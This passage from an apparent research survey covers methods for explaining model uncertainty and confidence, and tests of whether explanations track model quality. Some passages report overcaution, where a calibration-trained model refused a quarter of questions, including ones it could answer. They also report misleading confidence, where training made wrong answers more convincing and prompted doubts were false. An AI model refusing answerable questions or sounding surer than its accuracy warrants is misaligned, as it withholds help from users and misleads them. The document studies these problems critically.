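Schiller and colleagues add that the attributions must sum to the prediction and respond to it linearly. LIME and sampled Shapley values fail this condition because random sampling adds variance to their attributions even when all the models agree.

### The width of a conformal interval

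For numerical predictions, *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to the width of a conformal prediction interval. Suppose the interval for a house price is £60,000 wide with no information about the house and £40,000 wide with all the information in the data. The features' contributions then add up to −£20,000, perhaps −£25,000 for the location and +£5,000 for an unusual floor area. The same method can divide one end of the interval among the features, which is more useful when only that end matters, as with the highest level a river may reach.

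The method trains and calibrates a new model for every set of features, so 10 features require 1,024 models and 20 require more than a million. Sampling the orders in which features are added reduces the number of models to at most the number of sampled orders times the number of features. With 50 orders of 20 features, that is at most 1,000 models. Because the method retrains the model each time, the result shows how much each feature helps the learning procedure narrow its intervals, not how the existing model uses that feature.

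The choice of interval method matters more than the choice of attribution method. The simplest conformal method gives every case an interval of the same width, so every case also gets the same explanation. This design therefore needs intervals that widen for harder cases.

### Uncertainty explanations for doctors

Wang and colleagues' reconstruction method for medical data, described in the previous section, produces an estimate that is a sum of weighted reconstruction errors, one for each feature. The estimate therefore directly shows how much each feature contributes.

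In one case, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The prediction's overall uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "Smoker". An oncologist concluded that a yes-or-no answer about smoking was not enough and that doctors needed to know how much he smoked. Uncertainty attributions should prompt this kind of follow-up, but the 0.48 shows only that the method had trouble rebuilding an important feature, not that a more detailed answer would settle the case.

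In a user study, these explanations raised medical experts' confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones, compared with an uncertainty score alone. Tracking requires this pattern, and no other study in this section measured it.

### How researchers evaluate uncertainty attributions

Most uncertainty attributions have been tested only without readers. Schiller and colleagues evaluated several methods with eight measures, using wine data with 11 features and images of handwritten digits. They created their ensembles by randomly switching off parts of one neural network. The table shows results for four of the measures on the wine data. Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) compute attributions from inside the network, while LIME and sampled Shapley values compute them by altering inputs.

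| Measure | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Sampled Shapley | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between repeated runs (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Uncertainty left after replacing top features (lower is better) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Rise in rank of a feature made extreme (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |

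Sampled Shapley values rank the features in an almost unrelated order on each run, yet they score best on sensitivity to small changes. A few extreme cases dominate the average on that measure. The test that replaces the top features shows almost no difference between the methods. That test is also doubtful, because a replaced value can make the input unusual for the model and so create new uncertainty.

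The last row reports the most informative test. The researchers set one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its average and checked whether it rose in the ranking of features by their share of the uncertainty. The score is (old rank − new rank) / old rank, so moving from fourth to first scores 0.75 and moving from first to third scores −2. With 11 features, a perfect method would average 0.73 and a random ranking about −0.65. The two methods that use the network's internals are therefore nearly perfect on this test, while sampled Shapley values are close to random.

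On the digits, all the methods scored negatively on the same measure, from −0.14 to −0.44, though their rankings were almost perfectly repeatable. Schiller and colleagues made image patches extreme by inverting their colours, and suspect this may have been a poor test.

Schiller and colleagues also compared that measure with a new one, which checks the attributions against a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty spreads through the network. Both are meant to show whether uncertainty is attributed to the right features, but the correlation between them across cases was close to zero. They take this to mean that the two measures capture different aspects of quality. It could equally mean that one of them is mostly noise for individual cases, and the correlation can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

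None of the eight measures uses the true outcomes, so a method could do well on all of them while explaining uncertainty that has little to do with the model's errors.

### Counterfactuals for confidence

A counterfactual for confidence describes a similar case about which the model would be more confident or less confident. The best-known method is CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), which Antorán and colleagues published in 2021. It takes an input that the model is uncertain about and uses a generative model, trained to produce realistic inputs, to find a modified version that the model is certain about. The differences between the two inputs point to the features responsible for the uncertainty. CLUE requires a model that provides uncertainty estimates and gradients that the search can follow. The medical team objects that CLUE's synthetic inputs are not the patient's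 own data.

*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler search than CLUE and tests more aspects of users' responses than CLUE's user study did. A user might ask why the confidence is 70% and not below 40%. The method then looks for the smallest change to the input that moves the confidence past the requested level without changing the predicted class. In one example, the model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000. If he were a manager, the prediction would be the same but the confidence would fall to 30.1%.

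Le and colleagues define these confidence percentages as the difference between the probabilities of the two classes, so a confidence of 57.8% means the more likely class has a probability of 78.9%, and a confidence of 30.1% means it has a probability of 65.1%. A reader who mistook 30.1% for the chance of a correct prediction would think the model was worse than a coin flip.

Two studies had 90 participants each, one on incomes and one on employees who might leave their company. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw counterfactual examples in a table, and a third saw a graph of how the model's confidence changed with one feature. To test their understanding, participants answered ten questions about which of three people the model would be most confident about. They then rated their trust in the model.

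An earlier version of the paper, Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, gives the effect of each explanation compared with none:

| | Income, table | Income, graph | Employees, table | Employees, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

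The gain in understanding is large and convincing. An effect of 0.85 means that if one compares each person who had the explanation with each person who did not, the share of comparisons in which the person with the explanation scores higher is 85 percentage points greater than the share in which the other person does.

The evidence on trust is weaker than it looks. The 2023 version reports effects of at least 0.41 for all these results, which is inconsistent with the 0.21 and 0.34. The earlier version reports p < .001 for the effect of 0.21, but with 30 people per group the p-value would normally be about .16. The published value is consistent with a test that counted each person's eight trust ratings as separate observations. The other three effects on trust would still be significant at the usual 5% level.

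The studies found higher trust among participants who saw explanations, but did not test whether that trust was calibrated. Participants rated the model overall, once, at the end, and never had to decide whether a particular prediction was right. An explanation that made people trust every prediction more, including the wrong ones, would have produced the same result. The group without explanations also saw no confidence scores, so the scores may have caused part of the increase.

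Participants' written reasons show how they misread these explanations. In the study of employees, some features, such as job level, appeared as numbers. In the group that saw a table, 39 of the 41 coded errors about these features came from assuming that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number. In the group that saw a graph, 21 of 27 did. One participant saw an example with a daily pay rate of 400 and high confidence, and chose the nearest available value, 247, although confidence was higher at lower rates.

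A counterfactual can also suggest the wrong action. Learning that the prediction would be less certain if the service worker were a manager doesn't tell anyone what to find out about him. The explanation is more useful when an entry might be mistaken. If changing one unusual figure would make the prediction certain, that figure is worth checking before anyone relies on the prediction.

### Choosing a design

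What a developer can build depends first on the data and on access to the model.

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Calibrated Explanations | Labelled cases held back from training, and the model's outputs for altered inputs |
| Shapley values of entropy | Calibrated probabilities, and typical cases to fill in unknown features |
| Variance across an ensemble | Several versions of the model, and attributions without random sampling |
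| Attribution of interval width | The training data, and the means to retrain the model many times |
| CLUE | Access to the model's gradients, and a generative model of the inputs |

If a bank buys its model from a supplier and can only query it, the bank can use only the methods in the first two rows. Calibrated Explanations is the safer choice because it corrects the confidence before explaining it. The full version takes a fraction of a second and is worth using, since the fast version may not distinguish between applicants with the same score. A bank with very few labelled cases cannot correct the confidence well, so it should not present a detailed breakdown of that confidence.

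The choice of explanation depends just as much on the reader. A breakdown of the uncertainty is most useful to people who can act on it, such as a doctor choosing the next test or a developer looking for features that the training data cover badly. A loan officer who must decide at once needs only the calibrated probability. Counterfactuals suit someone who wants to learn in general when the model is confident, which Le and colleagues' participants learned well.

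## Written explanations that follow a language model's confidence

The charts and counterfactuals in the previous section show uncertainty mostly as numbers. A language model can express it in words instead, by writing "I am not sure" or by naming a step in which it has low confidence. Without special training or prompting, language models do this badly.

### What readers learn from default explanations

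Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge a model's answer from its explanation alone. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities and hid it from the participants. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Of the 301 participants, 122 saw default explanations. The "matched wording" rows in the table give results for a remedy described below.

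| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** (higher is better) | | | |
| Model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| **ECE** (lower is better) | | | |
| Model's confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

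The models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but readers of the default explanations did little better than chance at telling them apart. On the exam questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in certainty and length. Prompts made the model write that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Each explanation was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or a single sentence without reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is A."

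Readers' confidence closely followed how certain the explanation sounded. It also rose with the explanation's length, although longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single-sentence ones, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Both values are low because the researchers assigned the wording at random, so it contained no information about whether the answer was right.

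Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why a model with useful internal confidence writes such uninformative explanations. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after its answer, so the most likely continuation defends that answer.

### Choosing the wording by the model's confidence

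Their remedy sets the wording by the model's confidence p, using two thresholds:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a confidence of 0.60 gets "not sure" and one with 0.90 gets "sure". Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in AUC between readers and models. On the trivia questions, readers became better calibrated than the model, which was underconfident there.

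But the researchers only simulated this rule, and no participant used a system that followed it. Different participants had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers discarded every estimate whose wording did not fit the rule. If the model's confidence was 0.90, they kept the estimates from people who had read "I am sure" and dropped the rest. These people had no opportunity to learn that the wording could reflect the model's confidence, so readers of a real system might come to rely on the wording more.

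The researchers picked the pair of thresholds that gave the best results on the same data used to evaluate the rule, which overstates its performance. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65, still above the 0.59 for default explanations. The best thresholds were only 0.10 to 0.20 apart, so in practice the rule mostly sorts answers into "sure" and "not sure".

On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answers, and the matched wording did not make these more accurate. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one. Across all the exam experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39% of the same cases.

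### Three things that wording can match

Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time someone asks, and explains, "It is certainly Sydney, because the national government sits there." The wording matches the model's internal confidence, since the model never gives another answer, but not its accuracy, because the capital is Canberra. The stated reason is also false, although anyone who believed it would accept Sydney as the answer.

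Research on written explanations often mixes up matching the model's accuracy, matching its internal confidence, and reflecting the reasons that support its answer. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, word explanations according to the model's internal confidence but judge the result by accuracy. Only matching accuracy counts as tracking. Matching internal confidence helps readers only if the model is usually right when it is confident. Supporting reasons help only if the model finds better reasons for right answers than for wrong ones.

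### Wording that matches internal confidence

Several research teams call a model's expression of uncertainty faithful if each claim sounds as certain as the model is. This is narrower than faithfulness in the rest of this report, because it concerns only the model's confidence and not its reasoning. To estimate confidence, the researchers sample more answers to the same question and count how many do not contradict the claim. To estimate decisiveness, they have another language model judge how likely a reader would think the claim was from its wording alone. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the score for a whole response:

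F = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all claims

Its example is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains two claims. Suppose no other sample contradicts either claim, and "possibly" has a decisiveness of 0.6. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, so F is 0.8. The hedge lowers the score because the model was certain of the year.

A model that is nearly always certain could get a high score by never hedging. To prevent this, researchers group claims by confidence and weight every level equally, so a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a score of 1 means wording and confidence match perfectly, 0.5 means they are unrelated, and 0 means they are reversed. The paper also describes fine-tuning a model on answers whose hedges match the model's own confidence. *Hallucinations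 Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Such scores assume that models use hedges as people do. But if a model always wrote "perhaps" when its confidence was 0.9, a regular user could learn that the word meant 0.9. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models are consistent in this way, using 13 models and 11 datasets. They averaged a model's confidence over the sentences that contained a given phrase, then checked how well this average predicted its confidence in new sentences with the same phrase.

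The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on other datasets. It rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user who learned what a model's "perhaps" meant on trivia questions could therefore misread it on medical ones.

Different phrases also had similar average confidences. Most models ranked the phrases fairly consistently across datasets, but partly because Liu and Cohan counted having no hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For most models in this comparison, whether the model hedges at all is more informative than which hedge it uses.

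### Training on whether the answer was right

Researchers who know the correct answers can train a model to match its wording to its accuracy. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains a model on how a listener would react to its answers. The listener is a second language model told to ignore what it knows about the subject.

1. A language model answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times.
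2. The researchers delete the answer itself from each response, so that the listener has to judge by the wording. The listener accepts or rejects each response.
3. The researchers compare these decisions with the correct answers and rank the responses to each question. A right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects share first place. A right answer that it rejects comes next, and a wrong answer that it accepts comes last.
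4. They train the model on about 14,000 pairs of responses with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

The ranking is deliberately cautious, because it treats a false alarm as a smaller mistake than a convincing error.

Training with a simulated listener raised the AUC for Llama 3 70B from 0.53 to 0.80. Training it only to prefer right answers raised the AUC to 0.65, so modelling the listener made a large difference. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then showed people 100 questions with answers from a smaller model, Mistral 7B, and excluded the questions whose answers people already knew.

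| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that readers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers that readers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |
| **AUC of readers' choices** | 0.54 | 0.70 |

After training, readers accepted 47% fewer of the model's wrong answers and almost as many of its right ones as before. The AUCs are calculated from these counts with the formula in the section on faithfulness and acceptance. The model gave the same number of right answers before and after training, so the improvement came from how it presented its answers.

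Only five people took part, too few to show how readers in general would respond. Some of the gain may come from refusals. In the automatic tests, the trained Mistral model declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 1% before training, and the counts for human readers do not separate refusals from hedged answers. A refusal protects the reader from an error but gives no explanation, and the model sometimes refuses questions it could have answered correctly. For example, it correctly named a hit single from a Diana Ross album before training, but afterward replied that it was not familiar with her work.

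In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to whole paragraphs. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts from it. For example, the diagnoses to which a doctor assigns a 60% probability after reading the model's notes should be right 60% of the time.

The training has two stages. In the first, Llama 2 7B writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merges them into one that states how confident to be in each claim. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the merged paragraph can mention both and indicate which is more likely. Llama 2 then learns to write such paragraphs directly. At this point the wording reflects only the model's internal confidence.

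The second stage connects it to the truth. A simulated reader receives the paragraph and a related question, and divides its probability among the possible answers. The reward is

ln(probability that the reader gives to the true answer)

A paragraph scores −0.11 if it leads the reader to assign a probability of 0.9 to the true answer, and −4.61 if it leads the reader to assign 0.01. An earlier section explained that, under a logarithmic penalty, a model can gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. That strategy fails here because such a paragraph would lead the reader to assign almost no probability to the true answer.

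The researchers compared this model with one trained only for factual accuracy. Human readers' forecasts were better calibrated, and at least as accurate, when they read the calibrated model's paragraphs. With simulated readers, the benefit extended to science questions and biographies, neither of which was part of the training. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the comparison model states false career details as fact. The calibrated model gives separate confidence levels for different claims, which a single score for the whole paragraph could not do. It gives 75% confidence that he was a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and 50% that he designed cars for several others.

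Many of the model's confidence statements were plain percentages, so the experiment shows little about how people read vaguer phrases. The instructions also told readers to ignore what they already knew, which people rarely do in practice. Band and colleagues attribute part of the model's accuracy on biographies to less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* applies the calibration reward derived earlier to the numerical confidence a model states, instead of to a reader's reaction. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong, and finally its confidence. The researchers trained it on questions that require facts from several passages, with some of the necessary passages removed. On similar questions with all the necessary passages present, its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and its AUC was 0.69,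 compared with 0.50. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62% compared with 63%.

On six unfamiliar datasets, the average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. On a set of obscure factual questions, where the model answered 12% correctly, the ECE was still 0.34. When the researchers rewarded calibration alone, the model became perfectly calibrated but useless, because it stopped giving real answers and reported zero confidence.

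### Reasons that support the answer

A model can be right and suitably confident but give bad reasons. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, give the example of a model that correctly chooses the swallow in a question about animals whose young hatch from eggs. The model is almost certain of the answer, but it states in its reasoning that bats lay eggs. The researchers train models to be confident only when the written reasons justify it.

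Their reward uses three quantities. A is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. C is the model's confidence, taken from the probabilities of the answer options. Q is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the reasons support the chosen answer. It comes from another language model that does not see the correct answer and checks, among other things, whether the reasons rest on evidence, follow from one another and lead to the answer. An intermediate score T combines C and Q:

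T = 0.6Q + 0.4C − 0.6 × max(C − Q, 0) − 0.4 × max(Q − C, 0)

T is limited to the range from 0 to 1. It rises with both support and confidence and falls when they differ, more steeply when confidence exceeds support. The full reward is

R = A(1 + 0.2T) − 0.2(1 − A)C − 0.1 × max(C − Q, 0)

The first term rewards a right answer and adds a bonus of up to 20%. The second penalises confidence in a wrong answer, and the third penalises confidence that exceeds the support, whether the answer is right or wrong.

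| Answer | Confidence (C) | Support (Q) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.173 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.003 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.195 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.245 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.080 |

Correctness affects the reward far more than anything else, but the reward does not favour calibrated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and its reasons have a support score of 0.95. The expected reward is 0.763 if the model states a confidence of 0.70, and 0.776 if it states 0.95. With these weights, and for a given set of reasons, the expected reward is highest when confidence equals the support score, as long as the answer has more than about a 56% chance of being right. Below that, it is highest when confidence is as low as possible. The reward therefore encourages the model to base its confidence on how convincing its reasons are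 rather than on how often its answers are right.

Xiong and colleagues measure success by the alignment error, the average gap between C and Q. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on maths, medical and science questions, with 200 training and 500 test questions in each subject. The main published result is a reduction of up to 26.51%, which matches the drop in the average error on maths questions compared with training that rewards only correct answers.

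When Llama 3.1 70B scored the reasons, the alignment error was lower than with correctness-only training in all nine combinations of model and subject. With either of two other models as the scorer, correctness-only training had the lower error on medical questions for two of the three trained models.

The alignment error can shrink because the model's confidence falls to match its reasons, or because its reasons become convincing enough to match its confidence. The largest drop in error in the tables, for Gemma 2 on medical questions, comes almost entirely from more convincing reasons.

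| Gemma 2, medical questions | Untrained | After CoRA training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| ECE | 46.9% | 42.2% |
| Support for the chosen answer (Q) | 81.5% | 94.5% |
| Alignment error | 18.3% | 6.0% |

If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, which fell only from about 99% before training to about 98% after. Its reasons became much more convincing, but 44% of its answers were still wrong. The change is an improvement by Xiong and colleagues' measure, but it could make errors harder for readers to notice.

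Calibration improved most consistently in maths, where the ECE was lower than with correctness-only training for all three models. In the other subjects, it was lower for only two of the six combinations of model and subject. Wrong steps in a calculation are easier to identify than wrong medical claims, so the support score is probably a better guide to correctness in maths.

In a more direct test of tracking, Xiong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was right from surface features of the reasoning, such as its length, the number of steps and the frequency of hedges. On maths questions, the AUC for Qwen2.5 was 0.74 after CoRA training and 0.59 after correctness-only training. The other two models gained less than 0.03, which could be chance with 500 questions. In medicine and science, the AUCs after CoRA training were between 0.50 and 0.63. By this measure,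 the text became clearly more informative in only one case, and the test involved no human readers.

### Tone and specific doubts

"I am not sure" does not show why a model gave its answer, so changing only the tone of an explanation amounts to putting a confidence score into words. An additional experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, with 81 people, supports this reading. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, and in the published example the reasons stayed nearly the same. When the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' AUCs were 0.68 and 0.69, about as good as with newly written explanations. In an extreme case, the trained model in *LACIE* gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale for answering, with 100% confidence, that the attack on Pearl Harbor took place in December.

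A confidence score expressed in words can still be useful because it can apply to a single claim in a paragraph. Liu and Cohan also cite earlier studies in which verbal confidence helped people more than numbers did. But models use hedges inconsistently. Steyvers and colleagues did not show any group the model's confidence as a number, so their results cannot show whether words or numbers work better.

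Naming the source of the doubt could be more useful than either. A reader who learns that "none of the passages gives her place of birth" knows what to look up. If the doubt is genuine, naming its source would also explain why the model is uncertain.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* gives some evidence that writing out doubts improves the model's confidence estimate. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on the multi-passage questions, with and without the written analysis.

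| | With analysis | Without analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Training with the calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The reward made most of the difference, but the analysis helped in both cases. The researchers then trained other language models to predict from the written text whether an answer was right. Small models did better with text that included the analysis, while a model with 7 billion parameters did about equally well without it. The larger model could apparently find the solution's weak points on its own. People who lack the expertise to do so may benefit from the analysis as the small models did, though the researchers did not test this.

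The quality of the doubts seems to matter too. On maths problems, the analyses were generic and rarely mentioned particular steps. When the researchers trained the model first on step-by-step checks of 500 solutions, written by a stronger model, the AUC of its stated confidence rose from 0.67 to 0.78. The extra training may have changed other things as well, so this is not a clean comparison of specific and generic doubts.

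When the model wrote several new analyses of the same answer, its confidence usually changed little. The analyses may have contained the same doubts each time, or the model's confidence may have been set before it wrote them. In the second case, the doubts would not have affected the confidence number.

Prompting a model to express doubt can also produce false doubts. In one of Steyvers and colleagues' physics questions, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was not sure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. In a shorter version, it switched from its correct answer to a wrong one. A reader who followed up these doubts would waste time or be misled.

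Doubts are safer when they come from something the system has observed, such as a missing passage or a second answer that appears in many samples. The merged paragraphs that Band and colleagues used for training do this, since they can name the competing answers. None of these studies compared people who read a specific doubt with people who read a general hedge at the same level of confidence. Such a test would also need a group that reads doubts taken from an unrelated answer, to show whether people respond to the content of a doubt or only to its presence. A later section covers user studies of a related design, in which the explanation argues both for and against the answer.

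## Explanations that show how well a model performs overall

The explanations in the last two sections are meant to show how uncertain a single prediction is. The other target from the 2020 proposal is a model's overall performance.

Overall performance is hard for an explanation to show because it depends on the data as well as the model. The bank's loan model, for example, became less accurate in the resort town although the model had not changed. An explanation of one prediction doesn't show how accurate the model is across a set of data.

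### What one explanation can reveal about a model

Suppose two loan models treat salaried applicants identically, but one makes random predictions for seasonal workers. A method such as LIME explains a prediction using only the model's behavior on similar cases, so a salaried applicant gets the same explanation with either model. A loan officer cannot tell from this explanation which model is bad.

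An explanation can still indirectly suggest poor performance by exposing a bad reason for a prediction, but only if the reader sees that explanation. If one explanation in ten exposes a bad reason, someone who reads six chosen at random has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing it, and would need to read 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, they would not know the model's accuracy, since a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them may be right nearly every time on photographs taken in winter.

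### A test with graded models

The section on faithfulness and acceptance described a test that measures trust before and after a model's quality changes. Researchers can test explanations this way by applying the same explanation method to a series of models of known and decreasing quality.

1. Train a good model, then make worse versions of it in steps. Researchers can flip a growing share of the training labels, train on less and less data, or replace more and more of the learned weights with random numbers.
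2. Measure the accuracy of every version on the same held-out cases.
3. Explain the same cases with every version, and measure how much the explanations change.
4. Show each version's explanations to a different group of readers, and ask them how often they think the model is right.

The invented results below compare two explanation methods.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Readers' estimate, method A | Readers' estimate, method B |
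|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| 10% of labels flipped | 80% | 79% | 77% |
| 30% of labels flipped | 70% | 79% | 72% |
| Random weights | 50% | 78% | 55% |

Accuracy falls by 34 points from top to bottom. Readers' estimates fall by two points with method A and by 27 with method B, or 0.06 and 0.79 points per point of accuracy, where 1 would be ideal. Method A's charts may well have changed a lot in step 3, but readers either did not notice or did not know what the change meant.

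As in tests of single predictions, some readers should see the predictions without explanations, for comparison. Alternatively, researchers can show only cases where all the versions make the same prediction, so that any difference in the estimates must come from the explanations.

Researchers have run parts of this test, mostly between 2016 and 2022 and on small image and text classifiers.

### Choosing the better of two classifiers

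*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, tested whether explanations could help people choose the better of two models when the worse one scored higher on the usual accuracy measures. The researchers trained two classifiers to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts contained giveaways, such as authors' names, that would be useless anywhere else. For one classifier, the researchers removed many of these giveaways from the training data.

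| | Accuracy on posts from the same collection | Accuracy on new websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowd workers saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The researchers tried two explanation methods and two ways of choosing the documents, with 100 people for each combination. People were good at picking the cleaned classifier in all four combinations, and did best with LIME and carefully chosen documents.

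The selection method looks for a few explanations that together cover the most important features. A feature's importance is the square root of its total weight across all the explanations. Suppose a bank has explanations for four applicants, and every feature mentioned in them has a weight of 1.

| Applicant | Features in the explanation |
|---|---|
| A | Income, debt |
| B | Income, debt |
| C | Income, job tenure |
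| D | Postcode |

Income has an importance of √3, debt √2, and tenure and postcode 1 each. A and B tie for covering the most importance, and the method picks A first. B then adds nothing, while C and D each add a new feature, so a loan officer with time for three explanations would see A, C and D. Three explanations chosen at random would leave out D, the only explanation showing that the model uses postcodes, a quarter of the time.

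This is the most encouraging result on the question, but it has limits. The task required only a choice between two models, so people could succeed without realising that the better one was wrong about 31% of the new websites. The bad reasons were also easy to recognise, since a person's name is clearly a poor reason to classify a text as atheist. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment does not show how well people would have chosen without them.

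The same paper reports the husky experiment mentioned in earlier sections. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to treat snow as the sign of a wolf, then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model before they saw explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. But the students answered the same questions twice about the same pictures, and this repetition may itself have led some to change their answers. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a general version of this design with a control condition in which participants see only the predictions. The experiment also did not include a sound model for comparison, so it is unclear whether explanations would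 have reduced trust in a good model too.

### Random weights and wrong labels

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over the pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look different from the originals.

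The maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any model. Plain gradients, which measure how much the model's output responds to a small change in each pixel, did change.

The Integrated Gradients result matters more for tracking. The signed values in its maps lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the randomisation began, so a computer would detect the damage to the model at once. But the outline of the bird in the picture was still visible after several more layers had been randomised, so a person looking at the map could easily miss the damage. The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images, yet an analyst could have mistaken their Integrated Gradients maps for those of a properly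 trained model.

This check is a minimum requirement. If a method passes, its map changes when the model gets worse, but the new map might look just as convincing. Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. Researchers still use the check on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

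*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), a later study by some of the same researchers, came closer to the full graded test. They flipped 10% of the training labels for a classifier of birds and dogs. It was 88% accurate on new images, compared with 94% for a version trained on correct labels. The researchers compared the two versions' maps for the mislabelled training images. On an index where 1 means identical, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every attribution method they tried, so the maps barely reflected the drop in quality.

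They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated how likely they would be to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows median ratings by attribution method.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
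| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected a model with a randomised top layer and one that had to classify breeds it had never seen. Their ratings followed the quality of the models fairly well, but mostly for reasons other than the maps. Participants overwhelmingly cited wrong breed names as their reason for rejecting a model. The maps mattered only for the model that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that its highlights were in the wrong place, yet some recommended it anyway. The researchers acknowledge that people who cannot judge the predictions themselves might pay more attention to the maps.

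### Flaws that nobody has pointed out

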